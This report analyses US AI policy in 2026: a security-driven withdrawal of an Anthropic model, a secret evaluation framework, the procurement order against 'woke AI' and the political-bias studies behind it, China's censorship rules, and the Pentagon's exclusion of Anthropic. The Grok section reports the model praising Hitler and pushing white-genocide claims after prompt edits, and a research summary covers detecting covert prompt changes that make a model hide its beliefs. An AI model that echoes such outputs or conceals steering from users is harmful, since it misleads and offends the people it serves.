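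The government's intervention improved safety in some ways. Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of attempts, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests. It is much less clear that these gains required a worldwide shutdown. The US government had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but there was no agreed standard for how serious a weakness must be before a company has to withdraw a model. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

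### The framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that it went over the text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August. The AI Now Institute also lists Google as a participant. Neither the complete list of participants nor the terms they accepted are public.

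The administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. On 1 September Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. More than two dozen groups from the left and right then sent the White House a letter asking it to release the text, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, lists Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute among the signatories.

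CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Later that month the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the lawsuit. But the cyber director's office then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported around the beginning of November. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

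For the same reason, the public cannot tell whether the framework has delayed a release. No company has reported a delay. OpenAI began releasing Astra, its most capable hacking model, in early September, but the public does not know whether the government had access to it beforehand for 30 days, one day or not at all.

CAISI's reports might have filled some of this gap. But in June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reported halt (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI was still not publishing its research that autumn.

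### How much needs to be secret

The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models on the answers, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government worries about most. The administration could also argue that publishing a list of trusted partners would show foreign spies where to try to steal an unreleased model.

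These reasons do not apply to most of what critics have asked for. Protect Democracy says it wants the procedure, the terms that companies accept, the names of participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified tests or thresholds. The administration could black out a sensitive name and publish the rest. Without the procedure, Congress cannot judge whether the review works, and a company left out cannot learn why.

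Secret rules also favour companies that have read them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because they can plan their launches around the review. Small developers that have not seen the rules cannot prepare for it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that developers of open-source models were mostly absent from the August preview. This is closer to the advantage Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking than anything in California's SB 53, which is public and exempts small companies. But the White House chose to keep the rules secret, and there is no evidence that the large companies asked it to. Anthropic has publicly called for a "transparent process".

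Outsiders could check the government's work without making the tests public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes adding assessors from government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff can handle classified material and do not depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, but the assessors could check the benchmark in advance rather than examine every model. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests for hacking ability and publishes findings, so security and some openness can coexist.

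### Voluntary or binding review

One argument for voluntary review is Scott Kupor's point that legislation quickly becomes obsolete. Officials can revise a voluntary framework in a week if a new model makes the old tests useless, and companies may share more with testers who cannot punish them for what they find. A binding review could also slow useful releases, which is why industry representatives argued against the longer review in the draft order, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). A month's delay also matters to people defending software, because attackers may already be using a rival company's model or a Chinese one.

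Under voluntary review, the least careful company has the most reason to stay out. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. It is also doubtful how voluntary the review has been since 12 June. A company that refuses a request from the Commerce Department now knows that the department once took a competitor's product off the market within hours. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 before that happened, so the threat may not explain its cooperation, though it must have made refusal look riskier.

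In practice, the government already has some power to block a release, but no statute written for the purpose sets out when it may do so, what evidence it needs or how a company can appeal. Opponents of licensing reasonably fear that officials would abuse a formal power to approve models, but this fear applies at least as much to the informal power officials have now. A law limited to severe dangers, with published criteria and quick access to a court, would probably protect the public and the companies better. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July, come close to this. Anthropic called for a fair statutory process of this kind on the day the government shut off its models.

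### The danger of favour and punishment

Critics of the June export controls suspected a political motive. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Reuters reported that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation condemned the order (*US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism*, 2026).

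There is also evidence against a purely political motive. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can exploit software flaws better than any other model. Amazon, which raised the alarm, is a major investor in Anthropic and would lose money if the company suffered. During the dispute, Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable back on general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026). The controls lasted less than three weeks. Officials then asked OpenAI for a restriction as well. This request was gentler than the order given to Anthropic, but OpenAI had shown officials its model in advance and had not refused to make a change. The public evidence does not establish whether officials acted out of real concern about security, hostility to Anthropic, or both.

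Favouritism would be harder to notice than punishment. If two banks use the same software and only one becomes a trusted partner, that bank can use the new model to find and fix flaws in its software weeks before the other gets access. By then, criminals may have a similar model. An official who approves partners one at a time could reward a friendly company this way without writing anything down. There is no evidence that anyone has done so, but the government has not published the names of the partners it approved for Mythos 5 or its reasons for choosing them, so a rejected bank could not compare its case with theirs.

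## The order against "woke AI" and political control of what models say

Since July 2025 the Trump administration has used procurement to influence what AI models say about politics, in addition to testing what they can do. Executive Order 14319 tells federal agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. No agency is publicly known to have punished a vendor under the order, and nobody has shown that it changed any model's answers. But officials have been writing contract terms that would give them considerable power over vendors.

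### Where a model's politics come from

*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes four points at which a developer can shape a model's political answers, and the drawbacks of each.

- **Training data.** An LLM first learns from an enormous collection of text. If developers remove every document about an event, the model cannot describe it unless somebody supplies the facts later. If most of the text on a subject takes one side, the model will tend to take that side too, whether or not anyone intended it.
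- **Human ratings.** People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A company that let only conservatives rate answers about gun control would probably end up with a more conservative model.
- **Written principles.** Some developers write rules and have the model revise its own answers to fit them. Changing a rule takes much less work than collecting new ratings.
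- **The system prompt.** These are standing instructions that the company places before each conversation, usually where the user cannot see them. An engineer can change them in minutes without retraining the model.

Changing a model's training data is the most expensive option and the hardest to undo, while a new system prompt costs almost nothing and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. This difference matters for procurement because a company could satisfy the government either by giving agencies their own system prompt or by retraining the model that everybody uses.

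### From the order to the contracts

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. It gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

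The order sets two principles for the models agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars a model from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" and its developer from intentionally building in partisan judgements.

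As an exception to the neutrality principle, a developer may build in a political judgement if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it. A vendor can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so the order can be read as partly a disclosure rule. The order also acknowledges that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. If an agency ends a contract because a vendor broke the rules and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the model.

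The White House budget office told agencies how to carry out the order in memo M-26-04, dated 11 December 2025, the same day Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to ask every LLM vendor for its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. Large developers already publish most of this.

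An agency may ask for more if it thinks the use requires it, including system prompts, the kinds of answers that safety filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. It may also ask about any change made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one, which would include Colorado's as well as China's. Vendors generally do not have to hand over a model's weights.

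The memo exempts national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and military command, but encourages agencies to apply the principles there where feasible. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It also tells agencies to make the requirements "material" to payment, so a vendor that knowingly misstates its compliance may face a fraud suit as well as a cancelled contract.

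Agencies then began to write the terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, published a first draft in March 2026. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let officials test a vendor's model at any time with benchmarks they did not have to disclose. It also contained an "any lawful use" licence, a kind of term that became central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. GSA dropped the licence in June but made the neutrality duty stricter, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

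Without waiting for GSA, the Department of Energy issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May that took effect immediately and included its own contract clause.

| Document | What the vendor must do | Ideology named | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Follow both principles; disclosure can satisfy the second | DEI | Charge the vendor for removing the model |
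| Budget office memo, December 2025 | Supply documents and correct violations | None | End the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | DEI | Run undisclosed tests, suspend use, charge for removal |
| Energy Department letter, May 2026 | Keep default answers neutral, test for bias and check again every year | None | Withhold payment, suspend features, record poor performance, end the contract |
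| GSA draft, June 2026 | Ensure compliance | None | Run undisclosed tests, but reveal them if they are the basis for a penalty; charge for removal up to a cap |

As the wording moved from the White House to the agencies, it became less partisan but placed heavier duties on vendors. The order told the budget office to avoid "over-prescription" and give vendors latitude. But a vendor that must simply "ensure" neutrality has little latitude, because it can't predict every answer its model will give.

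According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, told GSA that LLMs produce probable answers and cannot be perfectly accurate. It asked GSA to require commercially reasonable efforts, which is close to the standard GSA had just dropped. The companies have an interest in weaker terms, but they are right that LLMs cannot be perfectly accurate.

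GSA's notice of the June draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August. GSA does not appear to have issued a final version. The Energy Department's clause leaves out the contractors that run its national laboratories, because the department found the policy too complicated to apply to research. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers sample contract language and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. Pentagon offices can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase.

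### The evidence that models lean left

The best case for the order begins with the government's responsibility for what it buys. An agency's chatbot answers citizens on behalf of a government that serves people of every party. Taxpayers can reasonably object to funding a chatbot that gives only one side of a political dispute, and most published tests suggest that many models lean left.

The test that drew the most attention came from the Washington Post in June 2026. The newspaper asked six models about 30 political questions written by researchers and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The figure was 70% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8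 and 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Only one of GPT-5.5's answers presented exclusively right-leaning positions, according to the Post's article as reprinted in Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*.

The results for Grok and for Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, are hard to explain by the politics of the people who run the companies. Gab advertises the model's "Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of Arya's answers gave only the left's arguments. Either a political lean can persist despite a developer's efforts to remove it, or the test exaggerated the lean.

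There is good evidence that the Post's test exaggerated the models' bias. The Post told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, repeated the test and removed these conditions one at a time. It then dropped questions where few real voters take one of the sides, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

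| Conditions | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeated without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Repeated without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

An answer can mention both sides and still favour one, so the LessWrong analysis also scored the overall position of each answer in the last group and found that a smaller lean remained. It placed 67% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, though only about 11% were solidly left. It judged 81% of Claude's answers even-handed and 16% centre-left. Other AI models did the scoring and a person checked samples, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the lean.

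Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors examined whether ordinary users also see a slant by asking more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models. Harrison (2025) reports that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. This method avoids having researchers decide what counts as left, but it measures perception, and a true statement can sound partisan to someone who dislikes it.

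Researchers have given models political quizzes such as the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic and a social scale. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* used such tests but called them an imperfect proxy that oversimplifies political beliefs. Scores can also change easily with the instructions a model receives. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the test while playing 200,000 invented characters, and collected more than 260 million answers. The largest models' answers spread over up to 49% of the political map, and every model moved toward the authoritarian right when its characters were described that way. A quiz score therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and the model may well answer differently in an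 ordinary conversation.

The companies' own tests give more favorable results. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure covers every kind of conversation, including recipes and computer code, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles politics. Anthropic used a Claude model to grade pairs of answers for even-handedness. Its Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but did not do what the user had asked.

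The studies support a moderate left lean in many American models under ordinary conditions. They don't show that developers introduced it deliberately, which is what the order's second principle forbids. The LessWrong analysis suggests several other causes. Models learn to rely on expert bodies whose conclusions on climate or vaccines Americans associate with the left. Developers train one model for users around the world, many of whom live in countries where conservatives accept public healthcare. Companies also train hard against bigotry, which may make a model respond cautiously to ordinary conservative views that appear near bigotry in the data. The liberal politics of many employees in the San Francisco area probably contribute too, mostly unintentionally.

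### Who decides what is neutral

Critics of the order can accept all of this evidence and still object that the government should not define neutrality. The order's text gives them good reason to worry. The only ideology it names is one held by the administration's opponents, and all three of its examples are of left-leaning model behavior. Two weeks before Trump signed the order, xAI's Grok publicly praised Hitler, an obvious departure from truth and neutrality, but the order does not mention it.

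The two principles can also conflict. If a user asks whether human activity is warming the planet, truth-seeking requires a clear yes, but an official who considers climate change a partisan issue might call that answer biased. The order also treats a model as biased if it incorporates concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Social scientists study both and disagree about them, so a model that avoided these subjects would describe the research less accurately.

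Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, write that there is "no neutral default" in how a model treats social identity. Their example is a model that helps assess a child for autism or attention disorders. Sex affects how adults interpret a child's distress and how readily they seek a diagnosis, so a model that ignores sex may repeat a long-standing failure to notice some children who need help. Supporters of the order might answer that a model can use medical facts about girls and boys without adopting a theory of social power. That is a fair answer in this case, but somebody still has to decide which claims are medical facts and which belong to the theory.

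Under GSA's drafts, an official would judge models using an undisclosed test. As with the NSA's hacking tests, the government has a reason to keep the questions secret, but it could publish the method and some sample questions, and let outsiders check the scoring. Otherwise, a vendor's safest course is to guess what officials would like. Trump has already called Anthropic radical left and woke in a dispute over military use of its models, not over how they answer questions about race or sex.

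The First Amendment probably allows the order's basic approach, because the government may choose what it buys and what its own chatbots tell the public. It has less freedom to use a contract to control what a company says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the programme the money paid for.

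By that reasoning, a system prompt used only for federal customers would raise few problems, while a demand that a company change its public chatbot would raise serious ones. The order falls between the two because it tells agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and companies usually train one underlying model for all their customers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. But the Court has not decided whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech, and no vendor is known to have challenged the order.

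As written, the order is ordinary procurement policy, and the option to comply through disclosure makes it milder than its title suggests. The order would become authoritarian-leaning if officials used it to punish a company whose model criticised the president. A later Democratic administration could also keep the clause and the secret tests but change what counts as dogma.

### China's content rules

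China's government controls models much more directly. Rules from August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid output that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. The rules apply to services offered to the public, whereas the American order affects only sales to the government.

Chinese developers use several of the methods described above to comply. They filter problematic material from the training data and build lists of forbidden keywords, according to Ball and Hackemann, who draw on press reports. The internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, plus 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must refuse. About half of the second set concerns political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Some services also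 filter finished answers. Financial Times journalists watched one model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

In a study published in 2026, political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3%. Refusals are the easiest form of censorship to count, but a model can also answer and leave something out. In its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, CAISI found that the company's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did.

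A government can also influence foreign models through their training data, without giving developers any orders. Waight and colleagues (2026) found that the datasets developers use to train LLMs contain text that the Chinese state scripted or curated. When they trained an open model further on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also answered more favourably when asked in Chinese rather than English. In a wider comparison, models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

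The extra-training experiment is the strongest part of the study because it isolates the effect of the text. The comparison of languages is weaker evidence, since Chinese and English sources differ in many ways besides state control. Ball and Hackemann cite two earlier studies that also found censorship in Western models' Chinese answers. These effects would not violate the American order, which forbids only judgements that a developer encodes intentionally. However, a model that repeated state propaganda might violate the order's truth-seeking principle.

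### Elon Musk's changes to Grok

A model's owner can change what it says without any government involvement. Musk repeatedly announced that he would fix Grok answers he disliked, on subjects including falling birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and Grok's answers then shifted quickly. Ball and Hackemann attribute the shifts mainly to changes in Grok's system prompt.

In July 2025, a user asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day Grok named low birth rates, a concern Musk has often raised.

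In September 2025, The New York Times tested several versions of Grok on 41 political questions from a survey organisation. By 11 July, updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. Musk could easily change an answer he had noticed but had much less control over the general direction of Grok's answers.

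The changes also had effects that xAI presumably did not want. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. In July, after being instructed not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, Grok produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. An engineer can add such an instruction in a minute, but it affects every conversation, and nobody can test them all first. A vendor that hurriedly rewrites its prompt to satisfy a federal neutrality test would run a similar risk.

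### Has the order changed American models?

Nobody has shown that the order measurably changed American models. The Post ran its test almost a year after the order and had no earlier results on the same questions for comparison. The LessWrong analysis rates GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as much more even-handed than models from 2024, but the order, better training or customers' complaints could explain the difference.

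OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than its earlier models. The order is very unlikely to have shaped GPT-5's training, because Trump signed it only about two weeks before the model's release in August 2025. OpenAI might still have expected political pressure, since Republicans had complained about biased chatbots for years.

Researchers have the means to answer the question. According to Fortune (2025), a team led by Sarah Cen put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day during the 2024 election campaign and collected more than 16 million answers. The survey ended before Trump took office, but it could serve as a baseline if someone asked the same questions again.

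Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect when a company changes the instructions in a model's prompt. They collected answers to the same general questions before and after a change and converted them into numbers that represent their meaning. They shuffled the two sets together many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they observed. The method classified 95% to 100% of cases correctly, including some in which the prompt included instructions to hide the model's belief in a conspiracy theory. In a test with a real Grok 4 prompt, it classified all 50 cases correctly.

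The researchers made these changes themselves, so the results are not evidence of what xAI did. The method shows that answers have changed, but not in which direction or why, and a routine model upgrade could also produce a positive result. To isolate the effect of the order, a researcher would also need to compare companies that sell to the government with similar ones that do not, and compare the version of a model that agencies use with the public one. Outsiders usually cannot see the agencies' version.

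### Alignment methods as tools for censors

Alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend, and much of AI safety depends on it. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building "a censor's toolkit". The same method can stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb or what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, depending on who chooses the goal.

They think the danger is growing for three reasons. More people get information from AI. In a survey of six countries, the share of people who used generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. A few companies in the United States and China supply most of the models, so a censor has few firms to persuade. More governments are also restricting speech, and a company may apply the strictest country's rules to all its users to avoid the cost of separate versions.

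Disagreement about what counts as harmful speech makes it hard to say when alignment becomes censorship. Ball and Hackemann set a high bar, counting a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. China's rules clearly meet this test, and the hidden changes to Grok probably do. The American order does not meet it as written, because vendors can comply by disclosing their choices. Secret tests that rewarded one party's views would come much closer.

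One reply is that censors don't need alignment research, since China keeps Western models out and keyword filters are old technology. The paper's evidence partly supports this, as most of its examples involve word lists, sets of questions to refuse and edited prompts. But crude methods are easy to notice. Users could see Yi-large delete its answer, and something had obviously gone wrong with Grok. Better alignment would let a censor change a model's answers on one subject without such obvious side effects, and might make it easier to build in loyalties that nobody outside the company can detect.

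Others reply that courts and constitutions protect people in democracies. Ball and Hackemann agree that the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering companies to censor their models. But it would not stop an owner from slanting a model, and may even protect the owner's right to do so. It also does little to stop a company from voluntarily changing its model to keep a federal customer.

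A libertarian might instead conclude that alignment research should stop. On this view, adults should decide for themselves what to read, and jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's safeguards, help protect that freedom, much as private networks help people avoid internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann reject this because unaligned models would help criminals and could harm vulnerable users, and because the danger increases as AI systems act with less supervision. Their argument is more convincing for weapons and autonomous agents than for political opinions, where a wrong answer does less immediate damage and users can look elsewhere.

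They propose keeping a variety of competing models, teaching people how AI can mislead them, and opening developers' alignment policies and data at least to independent auditors. They also want standard censorship tests that work without a company's cooperation, since a state that censors models will not audit itself honestly. Memo M-26-04 already lets American agencies request system prompts, filtering policies and bias tests. If vendors had to publish those documents, outsiders could also check whether a vendor had changed a model to please the agency buying it.

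## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude models, because the company would not let the military use them for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon then issued two supply-chain risk designations against Anthropic. Each is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it lets the government exclude the supplier from contracts. Anthropic challenged them in different courts, winning one case in August and losing the other in September. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the government-wide ban is blocked.

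### The contract dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Neither side disputes these facts, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

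National security agencies used Claude Gov, special versions of Claude with fewer restrictions than the commercial product. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select a target and launch a strike by itself. Both limits were only contractual, as Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

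In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's usage policy prohibits it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to other vendors.

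Amodei gave mostly technical reasons in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. It thought that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This last reason is about what the law should be rather than how well Claude works, so the Pentagon had some basis for complaining that a company was trying to make policy.

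### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

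Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

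A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting.

The formal findings came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations the next day. Michael cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its ability to change its models, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked these questions to the capture of Venezuela's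 president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and said Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Negotiations were still under way on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designations. Michael emailed Amodei that day about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

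### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that use the term "supply chain risk" but define it differently. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that the global trade in computer equipment left the military open to attack. The second, from 2018, covers federal agencies more generally.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
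| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | The statute does not require it | Required, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
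| Milder alternatives | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September |

Anthropic brought two cases because the 2018 law allows only the D.C. Circuit to review an exclusion made under it. The company filed suit there and in California on the same day, 9 March. The California case also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's announcement on X, neither of which was before the D.C. Circuit.

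On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

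### What Judge Lin decided

Lin decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Anthropic won most of its claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The government punished it for its speech (First Amendment) | Won |
| The government gave it no fair hearing (Fifth Amendment) | Won |
| Hegseth's announcement and the designation broke the laws on agency action | Won |
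| Agencies had no lawful authority to cut it off on Trump's order | Won against nine agencies; lost against five that had taken no final action and four that had not taken part |
| Trump's order exceeded the president's powers | Lost |

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. Lin relied on Hegseth's attacks on the company's "rhetoric" and "arrogance", and on Michael's memo, in which he treated its statements to the press as a reason the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not accept this, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

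The order of events is weaker evidence than Lin suggests. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied the threat to the clause. But Amodei had published an essay in January calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had given an interview on the subject on 12 February, so the dates fit either motive. Michael's memo is much better evidence, because in it a senior official explained the decision and gave the company's publicity as one reason.

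At a July hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of the hearing, describes the designation as unprecedented.

On the right to a hearing, Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The Constitution normally requires notice and a chance to reply before the government does this, and officials had shown no emergency that would justify skipping those steps. She thought a hearing would have mattered because Michael had misunderstood the technology. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle, but according to undisputed evidence from Anthropic, the company cannot reach a model running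 on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

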